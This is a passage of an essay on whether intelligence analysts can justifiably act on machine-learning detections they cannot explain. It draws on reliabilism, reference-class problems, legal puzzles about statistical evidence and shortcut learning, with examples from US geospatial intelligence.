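# Whether Intelligence Analysts May Act on Machine Detections They Cannot Explain

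## Machine detections and the judgments they feed

Intelligence analysis turns information about foreign governments, armies and armed groups into judgments that officials and commanders can use. *AI and Expertise*, by a US counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes this as delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner cannot stand beside an enemy's missiles, so both rely on an intelligence service to observe for them and do much of the interpreting. Over the past decade, the services have in turn delegated part of the observing to machine-learning models, which are programs that engineers fit to many examples instead of writing out as rules.

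The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) interprets satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. The data it takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, its director's testimony to Congress (Bredenkamp, 2026). The number of people who can read imagery is unlikely to triple too, so models go through the data first and flag what may matter. Each flag is a detection, which is a model's output that a particular object, event or pattern is present in particular data, usually with a score attached. Often nobody can say what in the data produced the detection, or why that should indicate the thing reported. The model may still have a good measured record, and an analyst then has to decide how far to act on that record alone.

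### From pixels to a flag

Suppose an agency is searching a million satellite scenes for 100 mobile missile launchers, which an army carries on trucks and moves often to keep them from being tracked. Each launcher appears in a different scene.

A scene reaches the agency as a grid of numbers that record how much light or radar energy the ground sent back. Long before the search, people drew boxes around the launchers in older images and labelled them. A training procedure then adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs matched the labels most of the time. There may be many millions of these weights. The labelling alone is a large undertaking. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of the agency's AI work in geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), includes a news item about a planned call for labelling services worth more than $700 million.

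When a new scene arrives, the software combines its pixel values with the weights to produce a score, say between 0 and 1. Engineers call this step inference. The software then flags every scene that scores above a threshold somebody has chosen, say 0.8. Whitworth (2025), then NGA's director, described the same sequence in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, in which collected data goes through the models and inference yields detections. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, he compared the technique to the airport gate that matches a traveller's face to a passport photograph, and said he wished his agency's task were as easy. The gate compares one face with one picture, and the traveller wants the match to succeed, whereas an army hiding launchers does not want them found.

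A score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that a launcher is present only if someone has compared past scores with ground truth (independent knowledge of what was there) and found that scenes scoring 0.9 held a launcher nine times in ten. If the agency lowers the score threshold for flagging an object, the software will flag more launchers, but also more fuel trucks and long, narrow sheds.

Two figures describe how a model performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the model flags. If it is 90%, the model flags 90 of the 100 launchers. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without a target that the model flags anyway. If it is 1%, the model flags 9,999 of the 999,900 scenes without a launcher. The base rate, which does not depend on the model, is the share of examined cases that contain a target, here one in 10,000. A flag's predictive value, the chance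 that the flagged case contains a target, depends on all three figures, so an analyst cannot calculate it if a vendor quotes only the first two.

### Who handles it on the way up

In the United States, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) builds and operates the government's reconnaissance satellites. It is also the main buyer of surveillance imagery for the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, while NGA buys analytic products and distributes the results to users, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained*. NGA runs models over the imagery or pays a company to do it. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes one such contract. Maxar, a satellite company, takes the pictures with its own and a partner's satellites, runs the models, and delivers detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars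 within hours, along with trends and anomalies.

An imagery analyst handles the next step, which Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who runs operations at NGA, described in June 2026. Computer vision goes through images before the analyst does and helps her choose which to look at. She then works out what they mean, and her observations go back into the system to improve it, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. Using a detection to prompt an analyst or to direct another sensor at the same spot is called tipping and cueing. It doesn't commit anyone to a claim about whether a launcher is there. A wrong tip wastes a few minutes of someone's time or a satellite pass.

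If the analyst does see a launcher, she sends a report with the place and time to an all-source analyst, who combines imagery with intercepted communications, accounts from human sources and public information. He wants to know whether the missile brigade is leaving its garrison, and what that would mean. He writes a finished assessment that gives decision-makers a judgment, how likely it is to be true, and his analytic confidence, which is a separate rating of how sound the basis for the judgment is. Reviewers check the assessment against the agency's analytic standards, and it goes to a minister or a general. By then, the detection may be only half a sentence beginning "imagery shows". The score, the threshold and the version of the model can easily be left out along the way, and the minister or general has no reason to notice that they are missing.

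A detection can also take a shorter route to a commander's screen, without passing through an all-source analyst. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find and track objects automatically in drone video and satellite pictures, and NGA took over the imagery side in January 2023. The resulting system, NGA Maven, feeds its detections into other platforms. According to Whitworth, it had 20,000 active users in May 2025, who reached it through more than 35 military tools. NGA Maven is easily confused with Maven Smart System, a product of the software company Palantir that puts satellite intelligence, unit readiness reports and social media posts on one screen for military planners. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains the difference.

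More detections are likely to take that route. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a permanent, separately funded programme and that its administration move from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office. Commands now draw up targets on the platform and hand them to people for review, but a former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that they could, in theory, start targeting directly from it (*Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). That is one person's reading of where the order could lead, and the Pentagon declined to discuss its plans.

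### Two ways of not knowing why

An imagery analyst usually cannot say why a model flagged a particular scene. This is an example of opacity, which means that a person cannot follow how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. Opacity has two forms, which people who complain about "black boxes" tend to treat as one.

In one form, the analyst lacks the skill or the access needed to explain a detection. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for all-source analysts that has not yet been peer reviewed, holds that most of them get little training in what AI-enabled outputs represent or how to evaluate them. Access is scarce because companies own much of the technology. NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, said in May 2026 that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build the most advanced models from scratch, and asked industry to fill the gap, as SpaceWatch.Global's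 *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reported from the field's annual symposium. In these cases someone else, perhaps an engineer at the vendor, may well know things about the model that the analyst does not, so training and better contract terms would help.

They would not help with the other form, in which nobody can follow the computation. An engineer can inspect the weights and repeat the arithmetic to get the same score every time, but he still can't understand the result, because the arithmetic consists of millions of multiplications and additions, and in general no single one of them stands for "eight axles" or "a missile tube". Scolese (2026), speaking of this form as director of the NRO in *Leveraging AI to Develop and Operate The World's Best Space-Based ISR Capabilities*, called explainability a major concern and an open research problem. He said that his agency needs to see how a model arrived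 at its prediction if users are to trust the NRO's data.

He said that to keep that trust in the meantime, the NRO tests and validates its systems, monitors them for falling performance, and documents how it developed them. These measures are sensible, but they concern how a system was made and how often it is right, and they don't explain any particular output. So while it waits for explanations, at least one agency that considers them essential is already relying on other measures.

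### The launcher and the ship

For the launcher, being unable to explain the detection may not matter much. The model flags a scene, and the analyst opens the image. If she sees a long truck with a tube on its back beside a treeline, she confirms the detection. If she sees a fuel truck, she rejects it. This is a checkable detection, meaning that she can confirm or reject it by examining the underlying data, without understanding the model. Once she has looked, her report rests on what she saw. The model only draws her attention to the scene, as a colleague might by tapping on the screen, and nobody would require the colleague to explain why he tapped.

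A cargo ship gives off signals all day from its navigation radar, its radios and the transponder that broadcasts its position. A model trained on months of recordings from thousands of ships might score each voyage by how far its emissions depart from the usual pattern, and flag this one. The analyst can open the data, but she finds columns of frequencies, pulse lengths and times, and she cannot see what is wrong by looking at them. Any pattern lies in small correlations across more measurements than a person can hold in mind. She cannot tell whether the flag is an error or, if the anomaly is real, whether it comes from a secret transfer of cargo at sea or from a new radar set.

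She could still learn the truth if a navy boarded the ship or a satellite photographed it, but that would be new evidence. Until it arrives, the machine's flag is the only evidence she has.

The ship is invented, but officials describe similar real cases. Scolese gave the example of data fusion, in which software combines measurements from several kinds of sensor. He said the solutions are "not always immediately verifiable" and the underlying measurements are often obscured, by nature or on purpose. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* makes a similar distinction between "AI-facilitated" outputs, which analysts could produce themselves but more slowly, and "AI-generated" ones, many of which no analyst working independently could have produced. NGA wants more AI-generated outputs. One purpose of ASPEN, its programme for modernising imagery analysis, is to search for unknown behaviours at unknown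 locations, where nobody has a labelled example for comparison.

This is why the dispute over unexplained detections mostly concerns the ship. An analyst can check the launcher by looking at the image instead of relying on an explanation, but has no such substitute for the ship. The analyst can report the ship only if the model's track record is enough to justify it.

Which of the two cases a detection falls into depends on what a person can see in the data, so the same kind of object can fall into either. A launcher under netting, or one that covers six blurred pixels, belongs with the ship. NGA credits Maven with improving its models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, though the page gives no figures. If the claim is true, then wherever a model exceeds the analyst there will be scenes in which she looks, sees nothing, and is wrong to reject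 the flag. Her check is most useful where the model is no better than she is, and there will be fewer such places as the models improve.

### When there are too many to look at

The volume of detections can have the same effect on a launcher in plain view. The search above produced 10,089 flags. At two minutes each, checking them takes 336 hours, or an eight-hour day for 42 analysts. Reading all million scenes at the same pace would take more than 4,000 analysts, so the search greatly reduces the work, but the satellites will pass over again the next day and produce more images to check.

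NGA's actual load is heavier. Whitworth spoke of sifting "the millions of detects we get a day". Spending ten seconds on each of one million detections would take about 350 eight-hour shifts. Most are presumably routine, such as aircraft on an airfield that always has aircraft on it, and nobody needs to open them. But a person or a rule has to select the ones worth opening, and the rest could be checked but in practice won't be. The variety of detections is also growing. Scolese said that the NRO now gives analysts object detection across hundreds of classes, built into the software they use.

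Human review can also become less careful while it formally remains in place. The second-day instalment of SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) describes a panel discussion of "yes-button fatigue", in which a reviewer has approved so many outputs that she approves the next one without really looking. The panelists wanted both policy and better technology to address it. The pace that some commanders hope for would not help. According to Whitworth, Army leaders want units to be able to choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour. He also praised a targeting cell of 20 people that had matched the work of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. At the rate Army leaders want, a cell of that size would have 72 seconds of one person's attention for each decision.

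Checking flagged scenes also cannot show the analyst what the model missed. In the launcher search, about 990,000 scenes carry no flag, and 10 of them contain a launcher. If she uses the model to choose which images to open, as Baker described, she will not find those 10 except by luck. When she tells the all-source analyst that a region is empty, she relies on the model much as she does for the ship, even though she could read any single scene in two minutes.

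### "Not touched by human hands"

Some products now go out without any human review. In June 2025 Whitworth told a Washington conference that NGA had adopted a standard template for them, bearing the words "machine-generated GEOINT". He said it lets readers, up to the president, know that the product "has not been touched by human hands". According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label includes a matrix that distinguishes automated exploitation, where software interpreted the image, from automated dissemination, where software sent the product out. Software also fills in the label. An NGA spokesperson said the agency could not release the template or its full text.

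The label makes reporting more candid, and Whitworth hoped it would lead readers to ask more questions. As he described it, though, the label only shows which steps a machine performed. He mentioned nothing that would give a commander the model's error rate on similar scenes or the reason for a particular detection. NGA separately accredits some models, a process that NGA (2024) describes as evaluating the methods a programme uses to develop and test them. In the same talk, Whitworth said that a human may need to double-check detections used for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. The agency therefore seems to accept both practices, and the choice between them is meant to depend on the stakes.

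The other agencies are moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed an intelligence report written without humans. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as the first of its kind, though that depends on whether NGA's labelled products count as reports. An error in such a product could spread quickly. That spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began to plan a response. The report was false and AI had played a part in it, according to unnamed sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The episode suggests how little time there may be between a report and a military plan,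 though it isn't evidence of how often detection models err.

An analyst with the flagged cargo ship in front of her, and no way to look for herself, could defend reporting it with a short argument:

1. The model is usually right on cases like this one.
2. It flagged this case.
3. So she may report it.

The first step depends on what "usually" means when real targets are rare, and on which cases are "like this one". A panelist at the 2026 symposium observed, for instance, that current commercial models do not transfer to the government's own sensors. The second step is a fact the analyst can read off her screen. The conclusion depends on what she does when she "reports", which could mean asking a satellite operator for a photograph of the ship or telling a president what it is carrying.

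## Whether a record of accuracy is enough to justify belief

The analyst's argument for reporting the ship leaves something out. Both of its premises are facts about a machine, and she wants to believe something about a ship. She needs a premise that gets her from one to the other. Philosophers have argued about that premise since the 1970s, mostly using examples with no machines in them. With the premise added, the argument runs:

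1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs.
2. Trusting this model's flags is a reliable process for cases like this one.
3. The analyst believes that this ship's emissions are abnormal because the model flagged them.
4. So her belief is justified, even though she cannot say what the model responded to.

Premise 1 is reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) explains it with Goldman's example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another. Reliability is therefore a tendency, which a single success doesn't establish. The person drinking the coffee doesn't need to know how the machine works.

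The theory suits instruments well. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) compares reliable beliefs to thermometer readings, which other people can verify from outside. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes a rival to its own position, which treats a well-trained stop-sign detector simply as a source of evidence. On this view, the detector's output is a reason to believe a stop sign is there, and nobody has to decide whether anything inside the detector means "stop sign".

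Durán and Formanek adapted the theory to computers and called the result computational reliabilism. They had scientific simulations in mind, which run through far more steps than a person could check. They argue that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process. Their theory is stricter than Goldman's, which doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. They thought Goldman's version didn't explain why scientists spend so much effort on testing, so they require a researcher who relies on a method to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They list four sources of such reasons: checks of the code and comparisons with measurements, agreement among differently built models, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

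Each of these sources also needs support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of support ends. The launcher's chain has a fairly natural end. The flag rests on the model's test results, which rest on images labelled by people who could see launchers. The ship's chain is harder to follow because somebody first has to decide what counts as an abnormal emission.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states a weaker version of the theory, in which reliability gives a person defeasible reasons (reasons that new information can overturn) to act on an output and use it in further deliberation. This is easier to defend than the claim that reliability justifies belief, and it would be enough for much intelligence work.

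### The criminal faces

Durán has since come to think that a track record, the measured history of a model's right and wrong reports, is only part of reliability. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used about 1,850 photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the chance that it ranks a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's. Durán reads this score as 95% correct, which isn't quite the same. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that overfitting didn't explain the original result.

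Durán still holds that nobody could be justified in calling a man a criminal on the basis of this network's output. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects crime to the distance between someone's eyes. He therefore looks for three kinds of indicator: how well the system performs technically, what scientific concepts and expertise are built into it, and whether it has survived testing and debate in wider communities.

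The example is persuasive, though perhaps for a different reason. If the network kept sorting new faces correctly in every city for twenty years, it would be odd to insist that its output was no evidence at all, even if this contradicted criminology. But few people expect that, and Durán doubts in a footnote that the accuracy would survive larger and more varied data. Background science gives us a reason to distrust the test. Someone who thinks a track record can justify belief can accept this, because the science is then evidence about whether the record will continue.

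Physical theory gives analysts more reason to trust detections of launchers than detections of secret cargo transfers by ships. The way a long metal tube reflects radar is well understood, so analysts have a reason to expect good results to carry over to new scenes. There is no comparable theory of how a secret cargo transfer changes a ship's emissions, so belief in those detections depends more on the record of accuracy.

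The example of the faces also shows that a label can imply more than the data support. "Criminal" meant that a person had been convicted or was wanted, and "abnormal", for the ship, means statistically unusual. A model could have a perfect record of finding unusual emissions without any record of finding smugglers.

### Lithium, and the double standard

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, made the best-known case for accuracy over explanation in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and they still give lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled account of why it works. London argued that doctors are right to use such drugs because trials show that patients do better on them. Theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so demanding explanations could lead doctors to favour treatments that make sense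 over treatments that work.

Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medical AI in 2021 and similarly argued that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result. They added that she needs further reasons, such as the patient's wishes, before acting on it.

London's argument seems right about medicine, and it sets a demanding standard for intelligence. A good drug trial assigns patients at random and records what happens to them. The doctor also sees her own patient again the next month, but the analyst may never find out what the ship was doing. London shows that someone with evidence as good as a drug trial does not need to know the mechanism, so an agency that cites him should give its readers evidence of similar quality.

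A related complaint is that people demand explanations from machines that they don't demand from each other. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this charge of a double standard to John Zerilli and three co-authors, who wrote in 2019 that human explanations often fall short of what critics ask of software. An imagery analyst with twenty years' experience, for example, may recognise a launcher at a glance, and the reasons she gives afterwards may have little to do with how she recognised it.

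There are two decent replies. First, Müller (2025) observes in *Deep opacity in AI* that the justification people owe each other varies with the context and becomes very demanding when much is at stake, as in court. A single standard for people and machines would therefore not always be lenient. Second, colleagues have some idea of when to doubt an unexplained human judgment, because they know that tired people miss things and that people see what they expect. Models make stranger errors, such as mistaking dough for a jigsaw puzzle, an example Vandenburgh (2023) mentions in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*.

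Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that soldiers can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgment, good character and some minimum knowledge of what the system does. They hold that nobody could write this judgment down as rules, so they propose to supervise an opaque machine with a human ability that is also fairly opaque. In their example, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and an operator reviews the video and sees that he has no weapon. This works because the operator can check the detection against the video. With the ship there is no video to review, and the operator's intuition would be a second unexplained detection, probably with no measured record of accuracy.

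The double-standard charge establishes that a missing explanation cannot by itself disqualify a detection, since that rule would also disqualify much of what experts do. Someone persuaded by the charge might also conclude that agencies should start scoring their analysts.

### Norman keeps a diary

Laurence BonJour published the classic objection to premise 1 in 1980. He imagined Norman, a clairvoyant who is completely reliable about certain subjects under normal conditions. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. According to reliabilism the belief is justified, but from Norman's point of view it is no better than a hunch, and BonJour thought it irrational of him to hold it.

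In Keith Lehrer's 1990 version, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer in the head of a Mr Truetemp, along with a computer that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know why he keeps thinking about the temperature, and he never checks whether he is right. He thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer denied that he knows it.

Both stories support internalism, the view that a belief is justified only by something the believer can use as a reason. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that AI chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist criteria for knowledge but fail internalist ones. Goldman's best reply was that Norman is less blameless than BonJour suggests. A man who finds beliefs about the president popping into his head should ask where they come from, and if he can't tell, he has a reason to drop them. This reply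 defends reliabilism, but it concedes that the believer's own view of the process matters.

Now suppose Norman spends a year writing down each hunch in a diary before he opens the newspaper, and 190 of 200 turn out to be right. He still has no theory of clairvoyance, but he has the same sort of evidence that leads people to trust a barometer, and it is hard to see what an internalist could still object to. Vandenburgh makes the same point about software, arguing that someone who thinks belief should fit the evidence can count an accurate model's output as evidence.

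A validated model resembles Norman with his diary, so his story is no objection to relying on such a model. But the justification then depends on the diary rather than the power, and the diary may be poor evidence. If the president spent 185 of those 200 nights in Washington, a man who wrote "Washington" every day would have done nearly as well as Norman. Vandenburgh notes that a model that hardly ever reports a disease found in 2% of patients will be right nearly all the time, whether or not it can recognise the disease.

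It also matters who has the record of accuracy. The agency's engineers may have the test results while the analyst has only the flag, and then she is closer to Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has the evidence that his implant is accurate when he does not. Durán would reply that science divides its labour and nobody checks everything. That's fair, and analysts depend on colleagues for almost everything they report, but she still needs some reason to think that the results exist and that they belong to the version of the model that flagged her ship. Wood and Rebera point out that engineers may retrain a system within weeks, too soon for anyone to finish reviewing the previous version. The previous version's results would be weak evidence of the new version's accuracy.

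### Which record is the right one?

Premise 2 depends heavily on what counts as "cases like this one". Epistemologists call this the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed against Goldman in 1998. Any belief comes from a process that fits many descriptions, and the process can be reliable under one and unreliable under another.

In the launcher search, the accuracy of the analyst's method depends on how the method is described. Suppose she believes that a scene contains a launcher because the model flagged it. If her method is described as believing the model's classifications of scenes, it is right about 99% of scenes, most of which are empty. If it is described as believing the model's flags, it is right in only 90 of 10,089 cases, or less than 1%. The second description is the appropriate one here because she is relying on a flag, but usually it is less obvious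 which description to use.

Suppose a different detector raised 2,000 flags in testing, of which 1,800 (90%) were right. Of the 2,000 flags, 200 came from snowy scenes, and 120 of those (60%) were right. Five of those 200 came from scenes with a type of launcher that the army has just introduced, and three of the five were right. This morning's flag comes from a snowy scene in a region where the army has deployed the new launcher. All three figures are accurate, so someone has to choose which one to use in judging this morning's flag.

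Hans Reichenbach described the same difficulty for probability in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. To give a single event a probability, one must first place it in a class of events, its reference class, and it belongs to many classes with different frequencies. One rule is to take the narrowest class that contains everything relevant, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) accepts only as a partial heuristic. One reason is that narrowing the class makes the record more relevant but also smaller. With only five flags, three of them right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that one can learn the average over a sufficiently large class from data, but never the probability of an individual case.

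Even a calibrated score, one checked against ground truth, reflects an average over the scenes tested, so a score of 0.9 may be less reliable in snow than in summer. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* argues that equal scores carry equal weight only if the calibration used the right reference class for every individual, and the right class may differ from one individual to another.

The choice also affects whom to believe when the analyst and the model disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers deferring to whichever is more reliable, but finds that a doctor can beat a model at one level of description and lose to it at another, so computational reliabilism doesn't settle the matter. Durán accepts that some systems are reliable only locally. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had done well in the United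 States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* denies that this is a real problem, since one can choose a prediction method that guarantees calibration on the sets one cares about. *On Individual Risk* (2014) finds no unambiguous solution but argues that people can often make reasonable, defensible choices. That is surely right for snow, because the agency can collect more snowy scenes and measure the software's accuracy on them. It can't do that for a launcher it has photographed five times, and the best it can do there is to have the software report that it can't tell. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) objects that high average accuracy overlooks unreliability in individual predictions, and proposes classifiers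 that distinguish inputs in a region of trust from those in regions of confusion or extrapolation.

The ship is again the harder case, because the analyst cannot see which similarities affect the emissions model's output. With the launcher, she can see the snow and ask for the accuracy figures for snow. The ship's voyage may look ordinary to her, with a common type of ship on a busy route, but differ from every test case in some correlation that the model depends on. Opacity therefore makes premise 2 harder to establish, even for someone who accepts premise 1. Someone who picks the reference class after seeing the flag can also get almost any figure he likes, so the agency would do well to fix the classes beforehand.

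### Gatecrashers, taxis and buses

Even a well-chosen record describes a class of cases, but the analyst wants to report on a single case. Lawyers have long worried about inferring one from the other. In a puzzle published by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. The chance that he is a gatecrasher is 50.1%, and a civil claim only has to be more likely true than false, yet almost nobody thinks he should lose.

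A higher probability doesn't remove the discomfort. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Thomson (1986) imagines two men who independently fire shotguns at a third. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The pellet is 95% likely to be Tice's, yet convicting him of murder on that ground seems wrong. In another case, a taxi causes an accident at night, and six of every ten taxis in town belong to the Red Cab Company. She suggests that people are uneasy because such cases lack evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the alleged fact. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked red to him. The company's share of the taxis has no such connection with this accident.

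Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, keep the probabilities equal. A bus does some damage. In one version a witness who is right about 70% of the time says that it belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and in the other the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness and typically refuse the market share. Had the bus belonged to somebody else, the witness would probably have said so, but the company would still own 70% of the buses. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (The clash of vocabulary is unlucky. A detector that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100% in the engineers' sense, and beliefs based on it have none in the philosophers'.)

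A detection at first seems like the witness's testimony. Light or radar from this particular scene caused it, and the pixels would have been different without the launcher. The model's use of statistics doesn't undermine the comparison, since Thomson allows that statistics can also have the right causal connection.

But suppose most of the training images with launchers showed forest clearings near garrisons, and the model learned to recognise the clearings. Armies do park launchers there, so the model is right fairly often. It would also have flagged this clearing if no launcher had been there, which makes its flag much like the Blue Bus Company's market share. Vandenburgh describes a real model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays partly from the space above patients' shoulders, because the positive and negative images came from different collections. He compares beliefs based on such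 models to the verdict against the bus company. He thinks these beliefs may be justified but fall short of knowledge because they could too easily have been false.

Whether a detection is evidence about this case depends on what caused the flag, which nobody knows when the detection is unexplained. The track record doesn't settle the question, because a model that recognises launchers could have the same record as one that recognises clearings. An analyst can settle the launcher case by opening the image. In the other case, the model may have flagged the ship because of something in that night's transmissions, or only because it has an old radar set of a kind that smugglers often use.

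*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) explains why the second possibility would be so damaging. It uses the likelihood ratio, which for a detector is how many times more probable a flag is when the target is present than when it is absent. Suppose that former offenders commit 80% of burglaries and make up 1% of the population. The paper argues that a suspect's criminal record then has a likelihood ratio of about 80 for the generic claim that he commits burglaries at some time. That is close to the 90 of a flag in the launcher search. But the ratio for the claim that he committed this burglary depends on how often former offenders commit burglaries like this one, say by day, in a rich district and with sophisticated tools. Nobody knows how often they do, so that ratio is unknown. An old radar set might likewise show that a ship belongs to a smuggling fleet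 without showing whether it smuggled anything on a given day.

They extend the point to witnesses. If nobody knows how far away a witness stood or how good the light was, they say we should admit that the testimony may be no evidence at all, rather than average over the possibilities. Applied to detections, this rule would make most unexplained ones worthless, which seems too strict. If witnesses in general are right 70% of the time, and nothing suggests that this one is unusual, 70% is a sensible estimate. The advice is better when the case is not typical of the ones somebody measured, as with the new launcher.

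An agency can also learn something about what causes the flags without following the computation. It can erase the launchers from test images and see whether the flags disappear, or add old radar signatures to recordings of innocent voyages and see whether flags appear. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, treats learned shortcuts as failures of "tracking", his word for whether a tool responds to the standards of the field that uses it. He thinks control over such tools comes in degrees, so partial tests like these would give an agency some control. But they go beyond a record of accuracy, and a vendor who reports only accuracy has not done them.

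### When nobody is on trial

Some of the courts' reluctance to rely on statistics has little to do with evidence. Enoch and colleagues argue that a finding's sensitivity should not matter to the law in itself. They defend the distrust of statistics because of its effect on incentives: if a company pays for accidents according to its market share, it gains little by driving carefully. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, which looks back on that account, also discusses the charge of "knowledge fetishism" against legal theories built on knowledge. If sensitivity carries no independent weight in court, an intelligence agency is hardly bound to require it.

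Much intelligence work also involves generic questions. Di Bello and colleagues note that profiles draw less objection in bail decisions, and they suspect this is because the judge is estimating a general risk of reoffending. Deciding where to point a satellite is similar. Enoch and colleagues remark that statistics can make it rational to avoid sandwiches from a deli with a bad history, whatever one is entitled to believe about today's sandwich. In the same way, even a flag from the radar set can justify photographing a ship.

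Unlike a judge, who must find for one side, an analyst can also write that something is likely and that her confidence is low. Vandenburgh argues that one should trust a model without further inquiry, or act on it, only when one is in a position to know that its output is true. Following this rule before acting would stop a warning service from doing its job, which is to alert people before anyone knows that a danger is real. But the rule is sound for deciding when to stop investigating, and a flag with no other evidence to support it should leave the question open.

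The legal worry applies again when a report accuses someone in particular. "This ship transferred weapons on Tuesday night" is as specific as a criminal charge, and the navy may board the ship because of it. The argument from incentives then applies too. If navies board ships for carrying old radar sets, obeying the law does not make an owner's ship any less likely to be boarded, and he can avoid boarding only by buying a new radar.

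## What an explanation adds to a record

An analyst who asks for an explanation of the machine's flag on her ship could be asking any of four questions, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

She may want to know how the model works in general. An engineer could tell her that it predicts each minute of a ship's emissions from the hour before, and that the score measures how far off the prediction was. That would give her a basic understanding of the model, but she still wouldn't know what was odd about this ship.

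She may instead want to know which part of this recording caused the flag. Engineers call this attribution. The software might mark eleven minutes, starting at 2:10 a.m., when the ship's radar pulses became shorter and more frequent. She can see that on a chart without knowing how the model is designed or why shorter pulses matter.

A retired sea captain could explain why shorter, more frequent radar pulses might indicate a secret cargo transfer. Navigation radars send such pulses on their short-range settings, and a captain who brings his ship alongside another at night wants short range. A captain crossing a fishing fleet would change the setting too. But the retired captain knows nothing about the model, and he would have given the same explanation if something else in the recording had triggered the model's flag.

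Or she may ask why she should trust the model here. An evaluator could show her that navies boarded 60 ships the model had flagged on this route last year and found that 45 had transferred cargo. This gives her a track record from suitably similar cases, which she can get without consulting the engineer, the chart or the captain.

A detection is unexplained if the analyst lacks either the attribution or the link from the marked feature to the target. She can use a record of accuracy only to judge whether to trust the model. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that developers can disclose a good deal even about a model nobody can interpret, such as the characteristics of its training data. That would help the analyst understand how the model generally works and decide whether to trust it, but she would still not know what happened at 2:10.

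### A good record for a bad reason

The best reason to want attribution is that a model can achieve a good record by responding to the wrong thing, such as the forest clearings that appeared alongside launchers. Engineers call this shortcut learning, and the best-documented cases come from medicine.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each network on the ranking measure that Wu and Zhang had used for faces, where guessing scores 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

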